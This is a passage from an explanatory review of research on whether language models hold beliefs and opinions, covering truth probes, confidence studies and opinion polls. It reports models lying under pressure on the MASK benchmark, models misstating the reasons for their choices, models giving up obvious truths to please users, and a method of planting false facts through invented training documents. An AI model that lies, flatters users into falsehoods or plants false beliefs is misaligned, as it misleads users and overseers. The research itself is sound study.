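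But better models won't necessarily act on their stated confidence in every task. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models could often say accurately how uncertain they were, yet acted as if mistakes hardly mattered, even when the penalties were severe. By contrast, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports a close correlation (0.76) between the beliefs five models stated and the beliefs researchers inferred from the models' actions. Anyone who wants to rely on a model's stated confidence should therefore test it on the kind of decision they care about.

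### Knowing more than the number

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a stricter test in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the same models to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. Wilder is a co-author, so this is not an independent check on his later work.

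Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it in only half of them. If the diagnosed patients turn out to have the disease more often than the rest, the model must have based its diagnoses partly on information that its stated probability didn't reflect. Researchers can detect this without knowing how the model weighs missed diagnoses against false ones.

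Yamin and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and two settings of GPT-5 on four medical tasks. In all 16 combinations, the model's decision helped predict the patient's true condition beyond what its stated probability did, though usually only by a small amount. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the prediction error by about 5 or 6% on average for DeepSeek-R1 and both GPT-5 settings, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The researchers also tested whether models' choices shifted in a consistent direction as their stated probabilities rose. The choices clearly did in nine combinations and clearly didn't in one, and the result was less definite in the other six.

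A model could pass both tests without holding the beliefs it states. Yamin and colleagues compare passing to surviving an attempt at refutation, and point out that a sophisticated enough model could still be deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

The tests also don't require a model to be right. A doctor may sincerely believe that a patient has a 60% risk when the true figure is 10%, and her decisions will reflect that belief. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) similarly found that models' stated confidence predicted what they would do with an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Stated confidence is therefore a poor guide to the truth, but it is still evidence of what the model takes to be true.

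### Probabilities that don't add up

Another objection is that degrees of belief have to follow the rules of probability. Suppose a model says that a certain patient has a 30% risk if he smokes and a 10% risk if he doesn't, and that he is equally likely to be a smoker or a non-smoker. Its overall estimate should then be:

0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20

Yamin and colleagues found that models' answers typically broke this rule by much more than a simple statistical predictor's did. Models that passed the tests about decisions did not necessarily do well on this test. Smolin and Wilder cite Chen, Jörke and colleagues' *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (2026) among the papers arguing that models' beliefs, expressed as probabilities, don't obey the rules.

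*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that when researchers collected a model's probabilities in different conversations, they often broke basic rules, such as that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1. Within a single conversation, stronger models were mostly consistent, possibly because a model can see its earlier answers there and fit the next one to them. If so, the model is consistent only within an instance, and we shouldn't expect its answers to be consistent across conversations.

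Models also have to change their probabilities by the right amount when they get new evidence, as ChatGPT did when it was told the marble was small. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* reports that larger and more capable models do this more consistently. But *From Prompts to Posteriors* found that models that didn't reason first couldn't do it reliably, even in a simple case with an exact solution.

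Smolin and Wilder reply, like the speaker in the seminar, that people break these rules too. A person may think it 70% likely that her train will be late and 40% likely that it will be on time, and nobody concludes that she has no beliefs about the train. This reply is convincing against anyone who requires perfect consistency, but it is less helpful for deciding how much inconsistency is too much. Predictions provide a better standard for that. If we can't predict from her two figures whether she will leave home early, we have little reason to call either of them her degree of belief.

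### Choices and the reasons given for them

Even when a model's choices are predictable, its explanation of them may be wrong. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) asked models to choose between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients keep taking them. The models had to pick the drug that would do most for patients over five years and name the rating that mattered most.

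Freedman and Toni estimated from the choices how much weight a model gave to each rating. These weights predicted its choices in new problems 80.4% of the time. But the rating the model named as decisive matched the one the weights identified only 61.0% of the time. In some of these mismatches, two ratings mattered almost equally. When one rating clearly mattered most, the model named a different one in only 11% of cases.

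When the weights and the model's own answer pointed to different ratings, Freedman and Toni tested which was right by removing one of the two ratings and asking again. Removing the rating that the weights identified changed the model's choice in 186 of 314 cases, while removing the one that the model had named changed it in 113. The models weren't naming ratings at random, since they almost never named an irrelevant one such as the symmetry of the packaging. Their answers about what influenced their choices seem to have been roughly but not exactly right.

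Because the models had a set goal, giving efficacy the most weight can reasonably count as believing that efficacy is what helps patients most. Without such a goal, the weights might look more like preferences than beliefs, since a buyer can care more about safety than price without disagreeing with anyone about facts. Freedman and Toni use Schwitzgebel's account of belief to credit the models with "superficial belief", but only in a weak sense that applies to these simple choices. They don't claim that it connects with the rest of what the models say about medicine.

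This result qualifies the finding that a single stated probability is highly informative. The two studies tested different models, but together they suggest that a model may be better at reporting how likely something is than at explaining why it made a choice. People can also misreport their reasons, for example by saying they bought a car for its fuel economy when they chose it for its colour.

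### Lying requires a belief

A model that says something false may be mistaken or lying, depending on what it believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief in order to get someone to accept the statement as true. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nobody is pressuring it to lie, provided the answer is consistent with its answers to related questions.

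In each test, the model gets a task that gives it a reason to make a false statement, for example about the American poverty rate in 2020. The researchers then ask about the poverty rate neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers agree with each other but not with the statement, the researchers count the statement as a lie. If the neutral answers disagree with each other, the researchers record that the model has no belief and don't count the false statement as a lie. The ten models whose scores they listed in 2025 lied at rates from 27% to 63%, but newer models have since replaced all ten.

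Ren and colleagues set aside whether models believe things as people do, but they still need to treat the answer a model gives without pressure as its sincere one. If the model has no beliefs, they have shown only that it gives a different answer under pressure, and they have no basis for calling the answer without pressure sincere. They also build the intention to mislead into the tasks instead of testing for it separately.

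Smolin and Wilder think that tests like theirs can provide a foundation for such benchmarks. For MASK, researchers could ask the model to plan a food programme whose size depends on the poverty rate. If the plan follows the model's neutral answer rather than the one the model gave under pressure, that is a good reason to treat the neutral answer as its belief. The existing results don't show this, because they concern uncertain cases such as whether Jamie is a werewolf, and nobody pressured the models to lie.

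### What a sceptic can still deny

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. Whether that denial is reasonable depends on what the sceptic means by "belief".

If only humans, or only beings with experiences, can have beliefs, then successful predictions have no bearing on whether a model has them. Someone who thinks belief involves norms can say that a weather forecast also gives useful probabilities, but the forecasting program has done nothing wrong if it rains when it predicted dry weather. Someone who thinks believers must be able to defend and correct their views with others will want to see the model argue about Jamie with the other players, not just vote against Jamie.

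Interpretationists have much less room to deny that the strongest models have beliefs, because attributing beliefs to these models predicts their behaviour well, at least in single decisions about yes-or-no facts. They can still ask whether 0.9 is good enough, or whether the predictions would hold up over a long task in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again, which Smolin and Wilder haven't tested. Dispositionalists who leave feelings out of their account of belief are in a similar position, while Schwitzgebel, who includes them, could credit the models with some beliefs* about patients but no full beliefs.

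A representationalist will point out that z is a number in Smolin and Wilder's statistics. The model's answers may fit z even if nothing in the network corresponds to it, just as a family's spending may fit a budget that nobody wrote down. As with the Canberra chatbot, she would want researchers to change a state inside the model and see whether its decisions changed.

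## Planted false facts and the search for beliefs inside a model

A waiter might tell every table that the fish is fresh because his manager told him to, but recommend the chicken to his own mother because he doesn't believe it. A language model could also make a claim without believing it. Researchers can easily get a model to say that cakes bake at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of the usual 350°F (about 175°C), but that answer alone doesn't show whether the model relies on the figure for anything else.

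We can only watch what the waiter does, but researchers can read and change every number in a model's network. Some use this access to look for an inner state that marks sentences as true, which representationalists require for belief. Others give a model a false fact and check how far the change spreads.

### What an inner state has to do to count as a belief

When a model processes a sentence, each layer of the network produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe takes one of these lists, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

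s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The probe classifies a sentence as true if its score, s, is above zero. Researchers find the probe's weights by training it on sentences they already know to be true or false. The weights define a direction, and moving the activations along it raises s. The probe takes only the activations as input, not the sentence itself.

A probe has thousands of numbers to work with, so it can easily separate true sentences from false ones for the wrong reason. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein therefore propose four criteria for calling an inner state belief-like. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

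Accuracy requires the state to be right about most things the model should know. A state that put Paris in Peru and got most other simple geography wrong would fail. Herrmann and Levinstein require this because a model's beliefs are supposed to help explain why it performs so well, and a state that is usually wrong can't do that. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, since a model trained on bad data might reasonably believe falsehoods, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a model trained on much of the internet ought to believe. Accuracy is easier to test, though only on settled questions, so researchers can't score a probe on a claim like "humans have free will".

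A state fails the coherence criterion if it marks both "Penguins can fly" and "Penguins cannot fly" as true, or if it treats "the cup is to the right of the dog" differently from "the dog is to the left of the cup". It must also be consistent across combinations, such as two facts joined by "and". Researchers can test coherence without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent state won't mark both "even" and "odd" as true. However, coherence is not enough, because a state that recorded what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories could be perfectly coherent and still mark "A famous detective lived in Baker Street" as true.

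Uniformity requires the same state to mark truth across different subjects. A state that marked truth in sentences about numbers but not in sentences about cities would fail. The criterion is partly practical, since it lets researchers train a probe on sentences about cities and then use it on subjects where they don't know what the model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model could track truth differently for each subject and still have beliefs in some sense. Failing this criterion is therefore weaker evidence against belief than failing the others.

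The last criterion, use, requires the model to rely on the state when it produces text. Suppose a user who wants to stay dry asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, and researchers push the model's activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the state. If it still recommends the umbrella, the state fails the criterion, however well a probe can read it. This criterion is difficult to apply because a belief's effects depend on the system's goals. A helpful model and one whose goal was to get the user wet would give opposite advice, though both would rely on the fact that umbrellas work.

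### Probes that couldn't handle "not"

These criteria respond to the failure of earlier probes. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and the probes were very accurate on other sentences from the same collection. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that none of the sentences contained a negation. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", even if the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences. Guessing would score about 50% on a set with equal numbers of true and false sentences.

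*Still no lie detector for language models* (2025) concludes that these probes fail to generalise in very basic ways, as do a second kind that Burns and colleagues trained to look for coherence. This is possibly because the probes learned to detect something that usually accompanies truth, such as whether a statement is easy to verify online. The result counts against two methods of finding beliefs, but it doesn't show that the models had no beliefs.

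Probes have improved since then. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier by Bürger and colleagues that separated clear truths from clear lies with 94% accuracy, using activations from layer 12 of the small model Llama-3-8B. Layer 12 is less than halfway through the network, so the model seems to compute whether a statement is true well before it selects the next word. But the first probes also looked good because they scored highly on clear cases.

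Researchers also check that a probe is reading information already in the model rather than learning the task itself. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer to a multiple-choice question from its activations while it was still reasoning. As a control, it trained an identical probe on random labels. If that probe had also done well, the original might have been learning the task itself. With DeepSeek-R1, a probe that could combine information from many points in the reasoning was right 88% of the time, compared with 32% for a simple linear probe. A simple probe may therefore fail only because the model spreads the information over many words.

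In July 2026, Mendozza and Søgaard applied all four criteria to language models. They used controlled linear probes on the main stream of activations and on individual attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. Large models did well on accuracy and use but were only moderately coherent. They met the uniformity criterion when the probes were trained on sentences about varied subjects, which suggests that some earlier probes failed because their training was too narrow.

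The results were especially good for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard think the results support attributing beliefs to models on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which is roughly the view that a state is a belief if it plays the basic role of one. The main weakness is that coherence was only moderate. If a state sometimes differs between two phrasings of the same claim, it may depend on the wording as well as the fact.

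### Teaching a model to bake cakes too hot

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false facts of four kinds, in most experiments one at a time in the model Llama 3.3 70B:

- Events from after the end of the model's training data, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.
- Conceivable events from before that date, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022.
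- Technical claims that sound plausible, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Obvious falsehoods, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. If two bodies move twice as far apart, the force between them really falls to a quarter, but under this law it would fall to an eighth.

For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, including background and likely consequences. They then tried to plant the fact in three ways. One was to put a persuasive text at the start of the conversation. Claude wrote 20 of these texts for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one. Another was to edit the model's weights directly with AlphaEdit, which replaces one short claim with another, such as changing 350°F to 450°F. AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage because the researchers had to break each description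 into single claims.

The third way was to train the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that agreed with the false fact. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web documents and put a marker at the start of each invented one. Without these precautions, the model mentioned the planted fact too often in reply to unrelated questions.

To test whether a model used the planted fact about cakes, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven. They also asked about safety rules in commercial bakeries and the cost of maintaining a bakery's ovens, which depends partly on how hot they run. A second model judged whether each reply fitted the false temperature or the true one, and the researchers left out unclear replies. Models that had read a persuasive text or trained on invented documents generally used the planted facts in tasks like these,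 though less so when the facts were obviously false, while edited models mostly did not use them.

The researchers then challenged the models in three ways. They told a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the planted fact. They also had Claude argue against the fact for four turns, pointing out contradictions.

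Models that had only read a persuasive text often gave up the planted fact. Those trained on documents usually kept it, and sometimes tried to persuade Claude of it. The researchers also tried getting another model, Qwen3-32B, to reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, but no method consistently weakened the planted facts. In one case, the model noted that 350°F was the common advice and still chose 450°F.

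| How researchers planted the fact | Did the model use it in related tasks? | Did it survive challenges? | Did an ordinary truth probe classify it as true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive text | Usually | Often not | Usually |
| Direct editing | Mostly not | No | Less often |
| Invented documents | Usually | Usually | Usually |

The invented documents failed mainly when the planted claim was obviously false. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The successes with recent events are also less impressive because many of the planted claims were already plausible to the original model. Slocum and colleagues had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and planted the claim that they hadn't happened.

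### When a planted fact looks true from the inside

The ordinary probes in the last column were trained to separate true from false answers to 200 general knowledge questions. Planting counted as successful only if a probe classified the false fact as true and the real one as false.

Facts from a persuasive text usually passed, which is surprising because models often gave up the same facts when challenged. Perhaps the probe detected what was true according to the text in front of the model. Someone reading a Sherlock Holmes story will agree that Holmes lives in Baker Street without believing that he exists. If this explanation is right, a probe can be accurate about ordinary facts without always showing which claims a model would maintain when challenged.

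Slocum and colleagues therefore tried a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the model, and also used 20 facts they hadn't planted. They trained a probe to tell true from false on 59 of these 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. They planted true facts too because the probe might otherwise have succeeded just by detecting which facts came from invented documents.

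The stricter probe detected most of the false facts. But when the researchers had planted the facts with documents, it missed all of those about events after the end of the training data and three of the five about earlier events. These were also the most plausible falsehoods.

The model may still have believed the facts that the probe did catch. The researchers found that the probe relied on features linked to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal a text seemed. The invented documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. The probe may have detected this difference in style, which would be compatible with belief, since a person can remember reading something in an excitable magazine and still believe it.

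The cake experiment supplies part of what was missing from the Canberra record, because the researchers changed what the model had learned and then looked at what it did. But training on documents changes weights throughout the network, so the experiment doesn't show which inner state makes the model set the oven to 450°F. Mendozza and Søgaard's method of pushing activations along a chosen direction comes closer to showing this. Researchers could combine the two by planting the cake fact, finding the state that marks it as true and then reversing only that state. If the oven code went back to 350°F, a representationalist would have good evidence that the model had a belief about cakes.

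### Sixteen models and the shape of the Earth

Models often held to the planted facts in an argument with Claude. But *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) found that models could be talked out of obvious truths. The study tested five facts: that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Moon landing happened, that 2 + 2 = 4, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

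They chose these as candidates for core beliefs, meaning beliefs that a person couldn't give up without revising many others. A person can be certain of a belief that isn't core. She may be sure what she had for breakfast, but little would follow if she were wrong, whereas she relies on 2 + 2 = 4 every time she counts her change. The researchers included Madrid's status partly because it is the least central of the five.

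The researchers challenged the models without offering evidence against the facts. They told a model that it only repeated its training data and so couldn't know anything, or that a true friend would trust the user. They also used its earlier concessions against it and criticised its way of arguing. They held five new conversations for each model and fact, and counted the model as giving in if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement in at least one. Admitting uncertainty didn't count if the model continued to affirm the fact.

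The first group consisted of eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4. All eight gave in to appeals to friendship and trust, typically after three to eight turns. In February 2026, the researchers tested eight successors, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. All eight of these eventually gave in too, but some rejected the appeals to friendship and gave in only to philosophical arguments or remarks about their debating habits.

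This doesn't measure how often models give in. A model that gave in during one conversation out of five gets the same result as one that gave in during all five. Sokol and colleagues say they were testing whether failures occur at all, not how often. They conclude that these facts didn't function as core beliefs under the conditions they tested, but leave open whether the models have other core beliefs.

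Llama defended a false baking temperature while other models gave up their position on the shape of the Earth, but the two kinds of opponent argued differently. Claude argued about cakes, and the invented documents had given Llama plenty of material for replies. Sokol and colleagues changed the subject from the Earth to whether a model can know anything at all. They observed that models held their position only as long as they had a reply. That could explain both results, though nobody has tried the same arguments on the same models.

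### Giving in, doubting and being polite

Sokol and colleagues' script requires the model to state the false claim plainly, without caveats. They excluded replies in which a model said it was only supposing something or going along with the user. But a model that obeys an instruction to omit caveats will also omit any words that would have shown it was humoring the user. Its statement that "the Earth is flat" may then show only that it followed the instruction. GPT-4o went on to describe a world in which the horizon is an edge and the Sun circles overhead like a lamp, but a novelist could write the same description without believing it.

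Suspending judgement is also weak evidence that someone lacks a belief. A student in a philosophy seminar may admit that she can't prove she isn't dreaming, but still leave early to catch her bus, which suggests she believes she is awake.

It seems unlikely that the models had no beliefs about these facts. At first they firmly rejected the false claims and gave evidence against them, and even after an instance gave up the correct answer, the model started from it again in each new conversation. The results therefore raise more doubt about whether an instance has beliefs than about whether the model does, because an instance may fail Schwitzgebel's condition that a belief* stays stable unless new evidence comes in.

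As with the Canberra chatbot, a follow-up task could show whether a model was only being polite. If it agrees that 2 + 2 = 5 but then pays a supplier four dollars for two orders at two dollars each, probably only its stated answer changed. Researchers could also present the same argument from a different source, such as a stranger's essay. A model that gave in to a disappointed friend but not to the essay would seem to be trying to please.

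To tell whether a model holds a belief weakly, researchers would need to test less important facts for comparison. If the model gave up 2 + 2 = 4 as quickly as the name of a minor river, it would seem to hold arithmetic no more firmly than trivia. Sokol and colleagues didn't compare the five facts with trivial ones, so their results don't show that models give up all facts equally easily. Researchers could also ask the model for a probability after each turn. If a belief was weakening, its probability should fall gradually, and fall more after a good argument than after a bad one.

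They suggest looking inside a model as it gives in, using methods like those in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024). In that study, researchers used probes to distinguish what an all-knowing observer of a story would believe from what its main character believes. Many attention heads carried information about the observer's beliefs. Probes couldn't read the character's beliefs from most heads, but they could from a group in the middle layers, with over 80% accuracy. If a similar probe showed that a model still represented the Earth as round and the user as believing it was flat, politeness would better explain why the model gave in.

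But if the probe showed that the model now represented the Earth as flat, the model might still not have changed its mind. In the cake experiments, a persuasive text was usually enough to reverse an ordinary probe's reading, even though the models often returned to the truth when challenged. The researchers would need to challenge the flat-Earth claim and see whether the model went back to representing the Earth as round.

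Nobody has tried the same script on people, so they might give in to it too. Sokol and colleagues expect people to say more often than models that they can't answer the argument but still think the Earth is round. They report that no model gave this reply at the point where it gave in, but this is partly true by definition, because a model that had held on to the fact wouldn't have counted as giving in. A fairer comparison would count how often people and models give this reply over whole conversations.

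### Does the search have to start from behaviour?

Friedman and Duede describe how researchers usually search for beliefs inside a model. The researchers pick a candidate state in the network and check it against a list of the typical functions of a belief. If the state performs those functions, they conclude that the model has the belief. Friedman and Duede think this kind of research needs to be anchored in behaviour.

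There are good reasons to agree with Friedman and Duede. Nothing in a list of activations is labelled "belief". The functions on the researchers' list, such as guiding action and changing in response to evidence, come from our experience of what believers do. The history of probes also supports their view. An ordinary probe couldn't distinguish a fact that a model would defend from one it had merely read in a persuasive text, and the researchers discovered the difference by arguing with the model.

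Herrmann and Levinstein reply that behaviour can fail to show what we want to know. They imagine a company that uses a model to interview job applicants. The model gives sensible reasons for its recommendations but may be relying on the applicants' race. Looking inside the model could reveal this even if every explanation it gives sounds fair. They add that we can get people to reveal their beliefs by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money, and the offer may give it no incentive. Their approach still considers behaviour, because their use criterion requires the inner state to affect what the model writes.

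Part of their case has weakened since 2024. They wrote that models had little behaviour to study, but agents now leave long records of what they searched for, changed and tested. And outside researchers can look inside only models whose weights they have, so Sokol and colleagues had to test GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 through conversation alone.

Inner evidence still helps with the model that learned the inverse cube law. The model calculated with the law but also called it false, so its behaviour supports two descriptions. The ordinary probes were least likely to classify obvious falsehoods of this kind as true, which is some evidence that the model had learned to calculate with the law without taking it to be true. We trust the probes here only because they had already agreed with behaviour on ordinary facts. Similarly, people first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with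 what felt hot or cold, and later relied on them to settle disagreements about whether a room was warm.

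## Asking models for their opinions

A researcher who plants a false baking temperature in a model can check the model's answer against the true one, but nobody can look up whether a city should spend more on buses than on roads. To find out what models think about questions like this, researchers have mostly used opinion polls written for people. They give a model a poll question, record the option it chooses and call that its opinion.

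### From a poll question to a "model opinion"

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built a dataset called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The dataset includes the answers of the people Pew surveyed, so the researchers could compare a model's answers with those of the American public or of any of 60 groups, such as Democrats or widowed people.

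They used the probabilities that a model gave to the answer letters as its next token, rather than having it write replies. They set aside the option of refusing and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the options run from A ("a great deal") to D ("not at all"), and a model gives them probabilities of 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. These add up to 0.60, so dividing each by 0.60 gives the model's "opinion distribution" of 50%, 25%, 17% and 8%.

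To compare two distributions on a question with N options, Santurkar and colleagues calculated:

agreement = 1 − W / (N − 1)

W is the average number of steps the answers in one distribution have to move along the scale to match the other. If everyone in the country said "a great deal" and the model always chose "a fair amount", the next option, W would be 1 and the agreement 0.67. If the model always chose "not at all", W would be 3 and the agreement 0.

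"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" (Santurkar et al., 2023) put questions from public opinion surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. On most topics, the models agreed with the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree on climate change. Training on human feedback widened the gap and moved the models towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. All nine models are now obsolete, but researchers still use the method.

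The method treats the probability a model gives an answer as equivalent to the share of people who choose it. But if half the public chooses A, each of those people may be quite sure of it, whereas a model that gives A a probability of 50% is a single respondent that may be undecided. The method also assumes that the model's view is among the options, and that the model would express the same view if someone asked in another way. Santurkar and colleagues do not assume that the model holds a view. They explain in a footnote that they write "LM opinions" for brevity, and that they see models as reflecting the opinions of the people involved in designing them. They therefore use "opinion" as a stipulated term for a pattern of answers. People can easily leave out this footnote when they repeat the results, as they can with Schwitzgebel's asterisk.

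### What happens without the pressure to choose

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire of 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 papers that had given the test to language models, ten of which used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four options. Röttger and colleagues gave the test to ten models without any such instruction. Three of the four GPT models and one other model never gave a valid answer, and even the model that answered most often didn't choose an option for about a quarter of the statements.

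They read 100 of the invalid replies closely. In 95, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion, typically by saying that as an AI it had no personal ones. It gave arguments for both sides in 63, argued for one side in 22, and refused to answer in only 6. At least 17 replies must therefore have both disclaimed an opinion and argued for one side, which suggests that a model saying it has no opinions is poor evidence of whether it leans one way.

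Adding pressure changed what the models did. In one prompt, the researchers told the model that the user would lose his job and his grandmother would die unless it picked an option. GPT-4 still hardly ever picked one, while GPT-3.5 usually did. The wording of the question also changed GPT-3.5's answers. It agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". Over ten such variations, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements. Röttger and colleagues conclude that researchers should test models in the ways people are likely to use them, and make claims only about those uses.

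A forced answer can still show which way a model leans, just as a pollster can learn an undecided voter's leaning by pressing her. Both models that Röttger and colleagues tested with varied wording stayed in the left-wing, libertarian quarter of the compass, even though they moved a long way within it. A model's general lean therefore seems steadier than its answer to any one question. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses similar findings to defend its use of the same test. The paper covers millions of answers, which would be too expensive to collect as free text, and acknowledges that the fixed options lose much of what a model might say. Its defence justifies using the test to compare how far models lean, but not to report what a model thinks about a single issue such as sex outside marriage.

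### One statement about free will, with and without "not"

Someone who agrees that humans have free will should disagree that they don't. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, used this to separate a model's stance from a mere habit of agreeing. They gave six models twelve statements, each in a normal and a negated form, and asked how far the model agreed. The answers run from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The score, x, is the average of these values, weighted by the probability, p(s), that the model gives to each answer s:

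x = Σ s · p(s)

Let x′ be the score for the negated statement. A consistent opinion requires x′ to be close to −x. A simple way to see how much of an answer depends on the content of the statement, and how much is agreement with whatever the statement happens to be, is to calculate:

content = (x − x′) / 2
agreement = (x + x′) / 2

The two middle columns below give the scores that Brockers and colleagues report for free will, and the last two apply these formulas.

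| Model | "Humans do possess free will" | "Humans do not possess free will" | Content | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | −0.99 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.03 | −0.91 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.62 | −1.82 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| DolphinMixtral | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

GPT-4o-mini agrees with the statement that humans have free will and disagrees just as firmly with the statement that they don't. Mixtral agrees with both statements. A poll that used only the first statement would have attributed the same opinion to both models, although Mixtral's answer doesn't depend on what the statement says about free will.

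An average can also hide indecision, where a model spreads its probability over several answers. Mixtral put almost all its probability on "agree" for both the normal statement and the negated one. DolphinMixtral, a version of Mixtral retrained to remove the usual restraints, spread its probability widely over the five answers to the normal statement but concentrated it on "neither agree nor disagree" for the negated one. Brockers and colleagues measure this spread with entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one answer and highest when it gives all five the same probability.

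Some failures come from the wording of the test. GPT-4o-mini disagreed both that "you can only be a moral person if you believe in God" and that "you cannot only be a moral person if you believe in God", but the second statement is hard for anyone to parse. The statements about composers are clearer. Grok neither agreed nor disagreed that Bach is a greater composer than Stravinsky, yet strongly disagreed that he isn't. On whether the Earth is flat, whether climate change matters and whether public health needs vaccinations, all six models correctly reversed their answers when the statements were negated. The contradictions were mostly about taste and philosophy. Another model's inconsistent choices between waffles and eggs were also about taste.

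Brockers and colleagues also had pairs of agents, both running on the same model, argue about each statement for five rounds. They gave each agent an opinion at the start and measured it after every round. Leaving out some smaller terms, their model of how an agent's score, x, changes in one round is:

change = α(y − x) + β(b − x) + γ(2 − x)

Here y is the other agent's score. The number b is the stance that the model tends towards on this topic, whatever opinion the researchers gave the agent. The last term is a pull towards "strongly agree". When the researchers negate the statement, b changes sign but the 2 doesn't, so they can estimate the two pulls separately. The pull towards b explained more of the changes than anything else, and b was usually close to the answer the model gave when the researchers hadn't assigned it an opinion. Most of the movement came in the first round. The pull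 towards "strongly agree" was strong in Llama and close to zero in GPT-4o-mini and Grok, the two most capable models in the study.

Agents therefore tended to drop their assigned opinions and revert to a default that the model already had. That default is a better candidate for the model's opinion than a single questionnaire answer, because the model returns to it after an argument. But four of the six models were small even for 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

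### Eight models on whether the world is safe

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* includes much newer models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Its eight models, from six companies, each answered two questionnaires ten times, with every question in a new conversation. One questionnaire has 18 statements about the world in general, such as "I tend to see the world as pretty safe", and 5,171 adults had already answered it. The other has 42 questions about topics such as human nature, morality and the purpose of life, with a total of 119 possible positions.

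As a group, the models rated the world as less good, safe, enticing and alive than people did. The gap was largest for "alive", which covers statements such as "What happens in the world is meant to happen". Rejecting such statements does not necessarily mean having a bleak outlook, since a cheerful person can also deny that events have a cosmic purpose. Another item on this scale is about events happening "in order to help me", and it is unclear what "me" should mean to a chatbot. The lower ratings for safety are easier to interpret, although the people in the comparison were volunteers, mostly American.

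The eight models were unanimous on 53 of the 119 positions in the second questionnaire. This count overstates their agreement, because a position also counts as unanimous if no model ever chose it. If all eight models always give the same answer to a question with three exclusive options, that one shared opinion adds three unanimous positions. The models agreed, for example, that political systems are unjust and that life is worth living. They disagreed on a few subjects, such as collectivism, which only the two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, endorsed.

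These answers were steadier than those of 2024. When the researchers reworded all 18 statements of the first questionnaire, the models' average scores moved by only 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 5. Averages can hide contradictions between answers, but the questionnaire also includes reversed statements, such as "On the whole, the world is a dangerous place", so agreeing with everything would raise a model's score on some statements and lower it on others. When the same model answered the second questionnaire on two occasions, its choices differed 13% of the time on average, compared with 22% for two different models. Claude Opus 5 changed its choices only 5% of the time, and DeepSeek V4 Flash 21%.

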